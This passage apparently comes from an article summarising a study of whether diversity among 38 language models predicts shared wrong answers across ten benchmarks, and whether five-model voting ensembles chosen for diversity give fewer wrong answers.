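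They then tested whether this measure predicts shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they accounted for some wrong options being more popular than others, by using the other models' answers to estimate how often two models would agree by chance. More distant pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22.

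From all 501,942 possible ensembles of five models, Tieman and Markou selected the 200 most diverse by this measure and compared them with other ensembles of similar accuracy. Each ensemble gave an answer if at least three of its models agreed on it, and otherwise abstained. Per 100 questions, the diverse ensembles gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones, while the others gave 12.7 and 71.6. The diverse ensembles also gave fewer wrong answers when both groups answered the same number of questions. When four models had to agree, the diverse ensembles abstained more often, and they gave no fewer wrong answers than the others when both groups answered the same number of questions. Tieman and Markou attribute the modest effect partly to the similarity of the 38 models, which may arise because their developers use similar data and training methods.
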